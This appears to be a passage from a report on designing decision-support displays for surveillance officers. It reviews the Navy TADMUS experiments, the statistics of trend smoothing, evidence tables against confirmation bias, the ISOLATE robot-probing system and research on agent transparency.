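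The track summary window listed the selected aircraft's identity, bearing, range, course, speed and altitude. Current values were cyan, and older or supplementary ones were grey. An arrow next to the altitude showed whether it was increasing, constant or decreasing. The same arrow appeared in small readouts along the bottom of the screens, where officers could watch the highest-priority tracks without selecting them. The officers' usual consoles lacked this arrow, which Morrison and colleagues called critical for judging an aircraft's intent.

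Another window, the track profile, plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. When an officer selected an aircraft, the software replayed that aircraft's history on the plot, so he did not have to remember earlier readings. Flight 655 would have appeared as a line rising towards the Vincennes.

The profile also showed weapon ranges as shapes on the same plot. An officer could see at a glance whether the aircraft was close enough to fire at the ship and whether the ship could fire at the aircraft. A menu let him switch to the viewpoint of another friendly ship, in case that ship was the target.

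The range of the ship's own weapons is known, but the range of the aircraft's weapons depends on what the aircraft is. Hutchins and colleagues describe the earlier version of the plot as showing the aircraft's worst-case range, which is prudent if the aircraft is hostile. But if somebody has labelled an airliner "F-14", a plot based on that label would show the airliner approaching the point at which it could attack, and the assumed range would look like a measurement. Designers can reduce this danger by drawing assumed limits differently from known ones and naming the assumption beside them.

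The map in the second version could show each track's past course, its speed as a line ahead of its symbol, and the commercial air corridors. An officer looking at Flight 655 could have compared its path with the airway it was following. Morrison and colleagues kept the map flat so that officers could locate aircraft quickly and precisely, and made a three-dimensional view optional.

In *Decision Aids in Airborne Command and Control Platforms*, a master's thesis on a Navy radar aircraft, Hines (1998) imagined three aircraft, one friendly, one unknown and one hostile, shown converging on a flat map. The lines ahead of their symbols show that they will reach the same point on the map at about the same time. To find out whether they might collide, the operator has to select one aircraft, read its altitude as text, remember it and then select another, and the hostile aircraft may turn in the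 meantime.

The track profile would show the altitudes as a picture, but Hines pointed out that it covered only one track at a time. A commander who suspected several aircraft of acting together would have to view their profiles one after another and remember them, although the display was meant to remove that kind of work. Hines preferred a three-dimensional view of all the aircraft. He ran no experiment of his own, and he accepted that such a view lacks precision for some tasks. A simpler remedy would be to let the commander put two or three profiles on one plot.

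### Testing the Navy's system

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight expert teams, mainly to study their captains and tactical action officers. Each team worked through four simulated peacekeeping scenarios, two with its usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The scenarios were crowded and ambiguous, like the programme's earlier ones. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and displays so that practice would not favour either arrangement, and they trained every team on both and gave it two practice scenarios.

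Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the prototype in 66% of the checks. The officers looked most often at its upper half, which held the track summary, the track profile and the response manager. Captains used it mainly to follow individual tracks and pending actions, while tactical action officers looked more often for numerical and sensor data. On average, officers rated its usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

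To measure situation awareness, the researchers stopped at set times, asked each team which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. The teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts with the prototype at the early and middle checks, but not at the late one. The researchers suggest that by the end of a scenario the critical contacts may be obvious on any display. Earlier recognition can still be valuable, since a captain may have only minutes to decide, as on the Vincennes.

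The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the prototype. They issued warnings and illuminated aircraft equally often with and without it. Illuminating an aircraft means pointing a radar at it in a way that its crew may take as a threat. Some of the experts who scored the runs argued that these are poor measures, because a captain who knows that an aircraft is harmless may rightly avoid provoking it. Their argument is reasonable, but the figures don't show whether a team chose not to warn an aircraft or forgot to.

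The teams exchanged less sensor data by voice when they had the prototype. About a fifth of all their messages were meant to clarify something. With the prototype, these messages were less often about an aircraft's speed, altitude or electronic signals, but just as often about a track's location or its response to a warning. The tested version displayed the first kind of information but gave little or no help with the second, which makes it more plausible that the prototype caused the change.

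Some limits of the test matter a great deal to anyone copying the design:

- Eight teams are few. Some of the statistics on communication also appear to treat their runs as 16 separate pairs, although runs by the same team are not independent.
- The researchers lacked the resources to test each window separately, so nobody knows how much the altitude arrow or the replayed history contributed.
- The tested version had no map of its own and was not linked to the existing one. It also had a window comparing each aircraft with typical threats, which the officers disliked and the designers later removed.
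- Hutchins and colleagues do not mention an altitude arrow in their description of the earlier track summary, so the teams may not have had one.

The results therefore support adding a well-designed set of windows to the consoles of that period, but they do not show that any particular window works. Morrison and colleagues also do not report how often teams fired on friendly or neutral aircraft, although preventing such mistakes was a main reason for the programme. The officers believed that the prototype would help them avoid these mistakes, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a count of the mistakes would be.

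*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes the Navy's plans for the last phase, in which it would study the system and training together. Training may matter as much as the display, because an officer has to learn what an ordinary track looks like before an unusual one stands out.

### Bringing information together

The Navy's officers talked less about basic data once it was on their screens. Australian researchers tested a similar idea on a simulated submarine, where several people have to combine their information to locate the surrounding vessels. Michailovs, Pond and colleagues compared two console arrangements in *Increased Information Integration in Future Undersea Command and Control*.

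With low integration, information stayed on the console that produced it. The sonar operator could see a contact's bearing and how fast it was changing, but the people estimating the contact's course and speed could not see either on their own screens and had to ask. The track manager's colour coding for vessel types also appeared only on the track manager's console. With high integration, each console showed the information its operator needed, wherever it came from. The designers based this version on an analysis of the work and on workshops with users.

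Sixteen teams of six novices took part in the first experiment in *The Impact of Information Integration in a Simulation of Future Submarine Command* (2021). Teams with high information integration built a more accurate picture of the surrounding vessels, and their members had better situation awareness and less workload. The accuracy score reflected the distance between each vessel's estimated and true positions, penalised delay, and gave extra weight to important vessels. For example, a warship within 5,000 yards counted nine times as much as a merchant ship more than 10,000 yards away, before the weights for course and behaviour were applied.

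In a second experiment, with 16 teams of five novices and a heavier task, the benefit for situation awareness appeared again, but some of the effects on team performance did not. Michailovs and colleagues had also changed the console designs, so it is unclear whether the first result was partly luck or the new designs were less effective. They tested only one expert team in the first experiment, too few to tell whether submariners would benefit as much as novices.

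Michailovs and colleagues had expected that integration might cause two problems. More information on each screen could distract people, and a team that no longer has to speak its information aloud could lose a shared point of reference. For example, someone who hears a colleague report a bearing may notice that it conflicts with her own. Michailovs and Pond (2025), in *The effect of information integration on team communication in a simulated submarine*, analysed how the novice teams worked together. Integration changed what people shared, how important each person was to the team's communication and who carried the workload, but the teams' overall structure stayed the same. The people at the centre of the communication network reported more workload, so a new display could shift workload from one operator to another.

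Talk was an unreliable substitute for a display on the Vincennes, but people who read the same screen may all accept the same mistake. The coastal watch could show the track and the cable on every console and still require an officer who thinks a label is wrong to say why aloud.

#### Context without an explanation of the software

A display can also help people judge advice from software whose workings they cannot see. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh tested this at Georgia Tech in 2022, in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Ninety online participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Software, which the researchers presented as an AI, proposed a landing path. All participants saw six charts of that path, with safe, risky and dangerous ranges shaded. After deciding, they saw whether the software agreed and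 could change their decision.

Some participants received no further information. Others saw the landing conditions, which were the positions of navigation satellites, the location of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of those who saw the conditions also had to answer a question about each one. None of the groups received an explanation of how the software reached its answer.

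Participants who saw the conditions made better first decisions. They agreed with the software, which was always right, about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those who did not see the conditions. Participants who saw the conditions were also much less likely to switch to the software's answer after disagreeing with it, which Srivastava and colleagues interpret as less over-reliance.

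This interpretation is shaky because the software never made a mistake, so switching to its answer was always correct. Final decisions were correct about 90% of the time whether or not people saw the conditions. The experiment shows that context helps people reach a good judgement of their own before they see the advice, but not that it helps them reject bad advice, which a supervisor has to do when a label is wrong.

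Participants who had to mark each chart as good, bad or uncertain performed no better than those who only looked at the charts, and they tended to report more mental demand and frustration. This suggests that, for the coastal watch, showing the cable beside the vessel's track is better than making the officer tick a box to confirm that she has looked at each one.

### How much to smooth

An arrow or a fitted line depends on several readings, and each reading contains some error. Suppose the coastal watch receives the vessel's speed once a minute, with a random error whose standard deviation is about 0.5 knots. If the software compared only the last two readings, the arrow would often point the wrong way. The software can estimate the trend more accurately by fitting a straight line to more readings and using its slope.

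The standard error is the typical size of the random error in that slope. For equally spaced readings with independent errors, it is

SE = σ / (Δt × √(n(n² − 1) / 12))

where σ is the error of a single reading, Δt is the time between readings and n is the number of readings. The centre of the window is (n − 1)Δt / 2 old. For a vessel steadily losing 0.25 knots per minute, this gives:

| Readings | Standard error of the trend (knots per minute) | Age of the window's centre (minutes) | Chance that the trend has the wrong sign |
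|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.16 | 2 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.055 | 4.5 | Less than 0.001% |

Estimating the slope from ten readings instead of five cuts the error by almost two-thirds, because there are more readings and they cover a longer time. However, the trend then describes an older situation.

This can mislead the officer about whether the vessel will reach the cable. Suppose the vessel slows steadily to 3 knots and then holds that speed. Four minutes later, a line fitted to ten readings would still show it losing about 0.14 knots per minute on average. An officer who extended that trend would expect the vessel to stop in about 21 minutes, after half a nautical mile. But at a steady 3 knots, it would reach a cable one nautical mile away in 20 minutes. After the same four minutes, a line fitted to five readings would show no change on average, although random error could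 still make it slope either way.

The designer also has to decide how large a trend must be before an arrow appears. Suppose the threshold is 0.2 knots per minute in either direction, and the officer is watching 200 vessels, all holding a steady speed. With five readings, about 41 of them would have a false arrow at any given moment, but with ten there would usually be none.

When a vessel really begins to slow by 0.25 knots per minute, the average five-reading trend reaches the threshold after three minutes and the average ten-reading trend after seven. A vessel that started at 8 knots would travel almost half a nautical mile in those extra four minutes. Any choice of window involves a trade-off between false arrows and delay. A longer window suits a list of 200 vessels, where false arrows would soon lead the officer to ignore all arrows, and a shorter one suits a vessel she has already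 decided to watch near a cable.

More frequent readings make the estimated trend more precise, within limits. If the speed arrived every 10 seconds, a four-minute window would contain 25 readings instead of five, and the standard error would fall from 0.16 to about 0.08 knots per minute without making the trend any more out of date. But the formula assumes that the errors are independent. If a slow swell pushes several readings in a row upwards, they contain less information than the same number of independent readings, and the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

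The officer should be able to see what time window the designer chose for a trend. "Slowing, last 10 minutes" is more useful than "slowing", because she can tell that the last minute or two may have been different. If a plot shows the individual readings as faint dots behind the fitted line, she can also see a recent levelling-off that the line does not yet reflect, and judge how scattered the readings are.

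### Clutter, scale and false trends

Showing every vessel's history soon fills a map. If 60 vessels each have 40 minutes of dots at one-minute intervals, the map has 2,400 dots, and the trail that bends towards the cable may be hard to see among the others. Hill and colleagues advise plotting only what a task requires and keeping extra detail in a box that appears when the user points at an item. They also recommend showing an exact number wherever the user needs a precise reading, since people cannot read a quarter of a knot off a small graph.

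Taking this too far leads back to Hines's complaint, because an officer who can see only the selected vessel's history cannot compare that vessel's behaviour with its neighbours'. One trawler slowing alone deserves more attention than six slowing in the same place, because the six may have found fish. One compromise is to give every vessel a short trail and show a longer history for the selected vessel and those near it.

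The scale of a graph can hide a change or exaggerate it. The fall from 8 knots to 3 takes up a sixth of the height on an axis from 0 to 30 knots, but more than two-thirds on an axis from 2 to 9. The time axis matters just as much. A 20-minute slowdown fills half of a 40-minute plot but little more than 1% of a 24-hour one, where it looks like a sudden drop.

Many graphing programs automatically fit the axis to the data. This is convenient for a single graph but dangerous when an officer compares vessels. Readings for a vessel holding a steady 6 knots might range from 5 to 7 because of random error. An automatic axis would spread that scatter over the full height of the graph, so the vessel's speed would appear to vary as much as that of a vessel that had really changed speed by 5 knots. Using the same fixed axis for all vessels of a similar kind avoids this. Where two measurements need different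 scales, Hill and colleagues recommend separate charts or a clear mark that the scales differ. Otherwise, the point where a speed line crosses a distance line may look important, though its position depends on how the designer set the axes.

Even accurate readings can produce a false trend. The distance to another vessel may be falling only because the observer's own ship is moving, so the display could mark an anchored boat with an arrow that means "approaching". The designer can avoid this by calculating the other vessel's movement separately from the change in distance. Gaps in the data can also mislead. If a vessel's broadcasts stop for 15 minutes and the software draws a line between the readings on either side of the gap, the officer sees a smooth change that nobody observed. A break in the line, or a dashed section, would show her where data is missing.

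The most convincing false trends come from joining two vessels' readings into one track. If the software attaches a fast ferry's earlier readings to a fishing boat's track as the two pass, the fishing boat may appear to slow from 20 knots to 3. Smoothing would make the error harder to spot by turning an impossibly sudden drop into a gradual decline. Before fitting a trend line, the software should therefore check whether a vessel of that size could have slowed so quickly, and mark the point where the track may have switched from one vessel to the other.

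## Displaying possible intent

Even with an accurate track, the watch officer may not know why the vessel is slowing down. Software could label the vessel's intent as "fishing" or "hostile", but it would have to infer this from speed, course and any other available data. An intent label would also be harder to check than an activity label. The officer can compare an activity label with the vessel's movements, but a hostile crew and a harmless one may move in the same way for quite a while. A display that includes intent therefore also needs to show the grounds for it.

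### A story for each conclusion

Building a story to explain the facts, as Navy officers sometimes did, is what psychologists call explanation-based reasoning. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied it in jurors. Jurors arrange the evidence into a narrative in which causes and intentions connect the events, and the narrative they construct determines their verdict. Hutchins and colleagues list the four principles that, on this theory, govern which story people accept and how sure they are of it:

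- Coverage: how much of the evidence the story explains.
- Coherence: whether the story is consistent, plausible and complete.
- Uniqueness: whether any other story explains the evidence as well.
- Goodness of fit: how well the story matches one of the available verdicts.

A display can probably help most with judging whether a story is unique, since it may seem to be the only good one just because nobody has tried to construct another.

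The designers of the US Navy's TADMUS prototype built a window called "basis for assessment" around this theory. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the software assembled an explanation for each possible conclusion, and each explanation had to account for all the data. When a fact contradicted the conclusion, the software added an assumption to explain it. The officer could read the supporting evidence, the counter-evidence and the assumptions he would have to accept. The window also listed missing information, which he might otherwise have overlooked.

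For Flight 655, the evidence for "threat" would have included its take-off from a partly military airfield, its course towards the ship and the unanswered warnings, and the evidence against would have included its climb, its civil code and its position inside an airway. To accept "threat", Captain Rogers would have had to assume that a fighter was imitating an airliner and that it carried a weapon it could use against a ship. The prototype would have put these assumptions in writing, although it could not have made him read them.

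The assumptions also help an officer decide what to do next. Morrison and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is a threat only if it is carrying a weapon. An officer who sees that assumption can send a friendly aircraft to look for the weapon.

### The slowing vessel in an evidence table

The watch officer's vessel could have a table of the same kind:

| | Fishing | Engine trouble | Interference with the cable |
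|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | 3 knots is a normal speed for towing a net | The speed has fallen steadily for 20 minutes | The vessel slowed and turned towards the cable |
| Evidence against | No other boats are fishing here today | The vessel has made a controlled turn and sent no distress call | The vessel is still broadcasting its position |
| Assumptions needed | The crew does not know about the cable or is willing to tow a net over it | The crew has not asked for help yet | The anchor can reach the seabed, and the crew knows where the cable is |
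| Expected next | A fairly steady 3 knots | A further loss of speed, then drifting | A crossing of the cable with the anchor down |

None of the evidence in the table is decisive, so the officer needs another observation. The most useful is the one whose likely result depends most on which of the three hypotheses is true. Suppose she can watch the speed for five more minutes, call the crew by radio, or point a shore camera at the stern. The table below gives the chance of each result under each hypothesis. The figures are invented, and in practice they would have to come from records or experienced officers.

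| Possible result | Fishing | Engine trouble | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speed stays at 3 knots | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| The crew answers "we are fishing" | 90% | 5% | 80% |
| The camera shows towing wires at the stern (best test) | 90% | 5% | 10% |

A steady speed or a reassuring answer would be strong evidence against engine trouble. Neither would help much in telling fishing from interference, since a crew that meant to damage the cable would probably also say it was fishing. Towing wires are nine times as likely if the ship is fishing as if it is interfering with the cable, so looking for them with the camera is the best of the three tests.

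Suppose the officer initially puts the chance of fishing at 90%, engine trouble at 8% and interference at 2%. If the camera shows no wires, she multiplies each figure by the chance of seeing no wires under that hypothesis (10%, 95% and 90%), which gives 0.090, 0.076 and 0.018. Dividing each by their total gives about 49%, 41% and 10%. Interference is still the least likely explanation, but it is about five times as likely as before, which may be enough to justify sending the patrol boat.

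The table, like the TADMUS window, is limited because somebody has to choose the hypotheses in advance. The crew may be waiting for another boat, and these three columns would not reveal that, however carefully they were filled in. A column headed "something else" would at least remind the officer that the list is incomplete.

### Comparison to norms

The tested version of the prototype had another window, "comparison to norms", for judging a contact by its resemblance to known types. It compared up to eight properties of an aircraft with typical values for threats and non-threats, using coloured squares to mark each property as a fit, a misfit or unknown. An officer could move the cursor over a property to read the details. For example, he might learn that the aircraft's radar signals came from a type of radar associated with the F-1, a fighter that could carry Exocet anti-ship missiles.

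The officers judge most situations by matching features, so the window should have suited them, but Morrison and colleagues report that they did not like it or use it as intended. The designers left it out of the next version. The officers did often consult its details of electronic signals, which suggests that they wanted the data more than an interpretation of it.

Morrison and colleagues do not explain the dislike, but overlap between categories may be part of the reason. Hutchins and colleagues note that officers generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet more of a potential threat, while many aircraft fly in between. For an aircraft at 15,000 feet, a square has to either show a fit with both categories or use an arbitrary limit that hides the overlap. Separate squares also do not show how properties combine. The slowing vessel's speed, size and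 turning might all fit "fishing", and the officer would then see a reassuring row of squares that did not show the cable.

### Do people weigh the evidence fairly?

An evidence table is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to discount evidence against it. *Expert decision-making in evolving situations* (Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner, 1989) looked for this bias in Army intelligence analysts. Pairs of analysts chose the enemy's most likely route of attack from three possibilities and stated their confidence. They then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported each of the two most likely routes, and nine were neutral.

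Taken together, the reports gave the analysts little reason to become surer of either route, yet they tended to grow more confident in whichever route they had chosen. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones, often treated them as neutral and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

Naval officers seem to have similar habits. In 1993, Barnett, Perrin and Walrath tested personnel trained and experienced in air defence. According to Hutchins and colleagues, the tests gave strong evidence of confirmation bias and three other biases, including availability, the tendency to judge by whatever comes most easily to mind.

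In a 1988 experiment by Tolcott and Marvin, displays that explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions reduced analysts' confirmation bias. Hutchins and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, do not say how large the reduction was.

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) repeated the main elements of the 1989 experiment and added a test of "analysis of competing hypotheses". Dhami et al. (2019) describe this method as one of several that the intelligence community adopted to help analysts think critically and avoid bias. Its matrix has a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, much like the table for the slowing vessel.

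The 24 participants, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, judged what caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The cause has never been settled. The three hypotheses were powder bags rammed too hard, a spark from friction, and a device planted by a crew member. Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. Half filled in the matrix as they read, rating each item from −2 to +2 for each hypothesis, while the rest filled it in only at the end.

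Participants showed the bias again. The more confident they were in a hypothesis, the more favourably they rated the next round of evidence for it. The correlation was 0.28 with the matrix and 0.36 without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

| Participants | Correlation with the matrix | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
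| Experience as analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

The matrix seems to have helped the beginners a great deal and the experienced analysts not at all. But these groups are tiny, and the researchers' statistical test treated nine observations from each person as independent. Cheikes and colleagues concluded that the method was not a robust remedy. They also cite an earlier experiment by Folker, in which the method helped intelligence analysts with one problem but not another.

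The participants mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 ratings. Their bias came almost entirely from giving unwelcome evidence too little weight. "Basis for assessment" sorted the evidence into "for" and "against", but people seem able to do that themselves. It may help them more to see how strong each item is, as in the table of invented percentages, which shows the officer that "we are fishing" is weak evidence and that towing wires are strong evidence.

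It is also uncertain whether the bias is widespread among professionals, since most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in a more recent experiment did not show it. But the bias is not the only reason to use an evidence table. With a table, an officer doesn't have to remember the evidence, and the table also helps the officer decide what to check next.

### Where the vessel could go

A designer can avoid some of these difficulties by showing what a vessel could do instead of what its crew wants. The simplest way is to project its path forward. If the watch officer's vessel holds 3 knots and its present course, it will reach the cable in 20 minutes. This projection doesn't require inferring the crew's intent, but it assumes constant speed and course, and the display should show that assumption.

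Errors in a projection grow with time. If the speed is wrong by σ<sub>v</sub>, the position after time *t* is wrong by σ<sub>v</sub>*t*. An error of θ in the course moves the position sideways by *vt* sin θ, where *v* is the speed. If the software also extends the trend in speed, an error of σ<sub>a</sub> in that trend adds ½σ<sub>a</sub>*t*². For a vessel at 3 knots, this gives:

| Minutes ahead | Speed wrong by 0.3 knots | Course wrong by 5 degrees | Trend wrong by 0.16 knots per minute |
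|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 metres | 40 metres | 60 metres |
| 10 | 90 metres | 80 metres | 250 metres |
| 20 | 190 metres | 160 metres | 990 metres |

The last column uses the typical error of a trend fitted to five readings a minute apart. After 20 minutes, the resulting position error is more than half the distance to the cable. Leaving out the trend also causes errors, because a vessel that keeps losing a quarter of a knot per minute would be about 390 metres short of a constant-speed projection after 10 minutes. The display could mark two positions, one for a steady speed and one for continued slowing, and let the officer see which the vessel follows.

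Measurement error is often a smaller problem than a turn by the crew, which makes the projected path wrong however accurate the readings were. A reachable area allows for turns by showing everywhere the vessel could get to in a given time. In still water, ignoring the time needed to turn and speed up, this area is a circle whose radius is the vessel's top speed multiplied by the time. A boat capable of 10 knots could be anywhere within 0.8 nautical miles after 5 minutes and within 3.3 after 20. The circle's area grows with the square of the time, so it is 16 times as large at 20 minutes as at 5.

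The circle soon becomes too large to be much use. In a busy strait, dozens of innocent boats could reach a cable within 20 minutes, and an alarm for all of them would be worthless. The officer would learn more from two times shown beside the selected vessel, such as "cable in 20 minutes at present speed, 6 minutes at top speed". The patrol boat needs 24 minutes, so it would arrive too late in either case. If the vessel's engine had failed and it were drifting at one knot, it would take an hour to reach the cable, and the patrol boat could get there first.

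The top speed is also an assumption. If the software looks it up from the vessel's declared type, the circle will be wrong when the crew has declared the wrong type. The officer should be able to see where the figure came from and change it.

### Ambiguity, deception and reading time

Some behaviour stays ambiguous however well a display presents it. Hutchins and colleagues say that an officer with full data would use about twelve variables to judge an aircraft, and that two or three alone often give no definite answer. A low aircraft that slows down may be trying to get better targeting information, or it may have an ordinary reason. An aircraft that does not respond to radio warnings may lack the equipment to receive them. "Unknown" has to be an acceptable result, as it was in the Navy's window, because software that must always rank one hypothesis first in effect gives the officer a label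 again.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem, because a crew that knows what fishing looks like on the screen can imitate it. Evidence that is hard to fake therefore deserves more weight. A crew can easily broadcast a false vessel type, but towing a real net past a camera takes equipment and time, and no crew can exceed its vessel's top speed.

An officer can also suspect deception too readily, as some of Tolcott's analysts may have done. She can fit any contrary evidence to a favourite theory by assuming that somebody planted it. A display can make this visible by requiring "this report is false" to appear among the theory's assumptions. A theory may still be reasonable if it depends on one false report, but she should be worried if it depends on four.

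Reading also takes time. The evidence table for the slowing vessel has about 100 words, which take 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The officer has time to do that for one vessel near a cable, but 60 vessels would take her 25 minutes, and by then the first tables would be out of date. In the Navy's test, officers found the text-based windows harder to use than those designed for a quick look, but they rated "basis for assessment" as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time.

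Drawing the evidence instead of listing it can save time, and *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (Cook and Smallman, 2008) examined graphical "evidence landscapes" for this kind of work. Another way to save time is to open the table only for cases that are both ambiguous and close to something valuable.

### When the cases are people

ISOLATE, a research system funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, helps a commander decide which people in a city district may be about to attack. *Automated Decision Support for Collaborative, Interactive Classification* (Jones, Bixler and colleagues, 2023) describes missions of one to three hours, too short to learn what is normal in the district. The system therefore sends ground and aerial robots to provoke reactions through what its designers call probes, such as saying hello, playing music, handing out water,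 asking to see identification or ordering people to leave.

Software classifies each person's movements as activities such as "move away" or "run", and uses these to estimate how likely the person is to be a threat. Another component recommends whom to probe next and how. The commander makes the final classification, but may let the system launch some probes itself, and can look up the reasons for each probe.

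Several of the rules could work against a frightened but harmless person. If uncertainty about someone is high, the system considers another interaction. If the person has a record of avoiding interaction, it considers giving them an "opportunity" to comply. If someone close to being identified as a threat is standing in a crowd, it considers flushing them out. When a person walks away because robots frighten her, more robots may therefore approach her, and she may walk away from those too.

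The rules rest partly on interviews with experts and partly on what Jones and colleagues call heuristic assumptions about how people with and without hostile intent would react. But people may avoid a foreign army's robot for many reasons other than hostile intent, such as not understanding its language, objecting to being filmed, or having had bad experiences with soldiers. If these reasons are more common in one group than in another, avoidance is weaker evidence of hostile intent in that group.

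Suppose that in each of two groups, 2 people in every 1,000 are threats, and 80% of threats avoid robots. Suppose also that 10% of harmless people in the first group avoid robots, and 30% in the second. Avoidance is then eight times as common among threats as among harmless people in the first group, but less than three times as common in the second. About 1.6% of the people who avoid robots in the first group are threats, compared with 0.5% in the second. Software that applied the first group's figures to everyone would overstate threefold the chance that someone in the second group who avoids robots is a threat. Even in the first group, it would be wrong to treat someone as a threat for avoiding a robot.

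Jones and colleagues tested the system in simulations and with role players in urban settings. Commanders rated the usefulness of delegating robots to the software at 3.66 out of 7, slightly below the middle of the scale. In a subset of the runs, commanders who delegated more also classified people more accurately. But role players do not react as residents would, and Jones and colleagues report no comparison between cultural or ethnic groups. Their accuracy score also subtracts the same amount for every error, so classifying a harmless person as a threat counts the same as missing an attacker, even though the designers particularly wanted to avoid classifying harmless people as threats.

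An evidence table would show the weakest step in such a judgement, which a screen showing only "possible threat" would hide. Under "evidence for", the table would list "walked away from a robot twice". Under "assumptions needed", it would have to list "harmless people here do not walk away from robots", which a commander who knows the district could reject at once.

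## Displaying the label with its confidence and reasons

Few vessels will ever need an evidence table. For the rest, the watch officer depends on the classifier's label and on whatever the designer puts beside it. For the vessel slowing down near the cable, the display could show this:

| Item | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Category | Fishing (activity) |
| Source | Classifier |
| Last change | 4 minutes ago, from "navigation" |
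| Confidence | About 88% |
| Reason | Speed below 4 knots |
| Not considered | Position of the cable |

The source of a label matters because the same word can be based on very different evidence. "Fishing" might come from the classifier, from what the vessel's crew broadcast, or from a patrol boat crew that has seen the nets. On the Vincennes, a crew member entered the tag "F-14" by hand, and anyone who mistook it for the combat system's identification would have given it too much weight.

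If the display shows when the label last changed, the officer can check the track to see whether the vessel did something new at that moment or its score merely crossed the classifier's threshold. A classifier that recalculates every minute can produce a fresh label from a position that is 15 minutes old, in which case the display should show both the time of the calculation and the time of the position.

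### Categories and "unknown"

Categories are most useful when the supervisor would respond to each one differently. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of trawling at 45%, of setting nets at 40% and of engine trouble at 15%. The label "trawling" would be wrong more often than right, but "fishing" would be right 85% of the time. In open water the officer would treat both kinds of fishing alike, so the broader label serves her better. Near a cable she may need to know which kind it is, because a trawl can drag along the seabed.

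A label can also be more precise than the criteria behind it, as "anti-radiation missile" was when the Patriot crew shot down the Tornado.

A classifier without an "unknown" category has to give every case one of its labels. How often it should use "unknown" depends on how serious errors are. Let *c* be the chance that the label is right, *E* the loss from a wrong label that nobody notices, and *R* the loss from having the officer examine the vessel. If she always identifies the vessel correctly when she examines it, "unknown" has the lower expected loss whenever (1 − *c*)*E* is greater than *R*. If *E* is ten times *R*, the software should use "unknown" for every label with less than a 90% chance of being right. If *E* is a hundred times *R*, as it might be near a cable, the limit rises to 99%.

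A classifier that labels too many vessels "unknown" leaves the officer with too much work. If it labels 60 out of 200 this way and each takes two minutes to examine, the officer needs two hours for them.

"Unknown" can also mean several things. The classifier may have too few readings, in which case the officer can wait for more. The readings may fit two categories equally well, so she needs evidence that separates them. Or the case may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which is a reason to distrust any label it gives. The display can give the reason in a few words beside "unknown". The category should not include a guess about danger, as "unknown, assumed enemy" did on the Vincennes.

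People find a middle category hard to use even without a classifier. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people, mostly students, to sort simulated vessels by counting suspicious features. A vessel with up to two of the seven features was "friendly", one with three or four was "uncertain", and one with five or more was "suspect". Participants recognised at least 95% of the friendly vessels, but only 60% to 75% of the suspect ones. Most errors involved the "uncertain" category, and participants rarely confused friendly with suspect. When they made errors, they tended to choose the less threatening category.

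Schulze and colleagues interpret this as caution about raising a false alarm. The features also changed twice during each 12-minute scenario, so some participants may not have gone back to vessels they had already classified. In this task, "uncertain" meant a moderate amount of suspicious evidence rather than too little evidence to judge. A display that used one word for both would confuse its users further.

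### The transparency model

The most widely used scheme for deciding what to show about an automated system comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define three levels of information. Applied to the slowing vessel, they look like this:

| Level | Information about the automation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | It proposes the label "fishing" |
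| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | The speed is below 4 knots |
| 3 | What it projects will happen, with the uncertainty | The label will change back if the speed rises above 4 knots; confidence is about 88% |

The levels are modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they describe what an interface shows rather than what a person knows. They also do not have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency an operator may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning.

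Displaying a label with its confidence and reasons is meant to produce calibrated trust, which means that people rely on a system as much as it deserves. Transparency should not increase trust in every system, because showing how an unreliable one works should make people trust it less.

The model fits robots and planning software better than it fits a classifier, which has no plans to show. A display could also cover all three levels for the classifier and still not show the watch officer the cable, because the classifier never used the cable's position. The officer therefore needs a good display of the vessel and its surroundings as well as transparency about the software.

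### Does transparency help?

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed the experiments in safety-critical fields. They screened 1,575 papers and found 17 that compared different amounts of transparency and measured at least one of the outcomes in their title. The results depended on what people had to do:

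| Task | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | 6 | Mostly better judgement of proposals; mixed effects on speed | Mixed results in the one study that measured it | No change |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower |
| Monitor only | 6 | No effect in the one study that measured it | Mostly unchanged | Mixed |

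An officer who approves each proposed label is doing a task like the one in the first row. If labels stand unless she overrules them, her job is more like the tasks in the other two rows. The closer it gets to pure monitoring, the weaker the evidence that transparency will help her.

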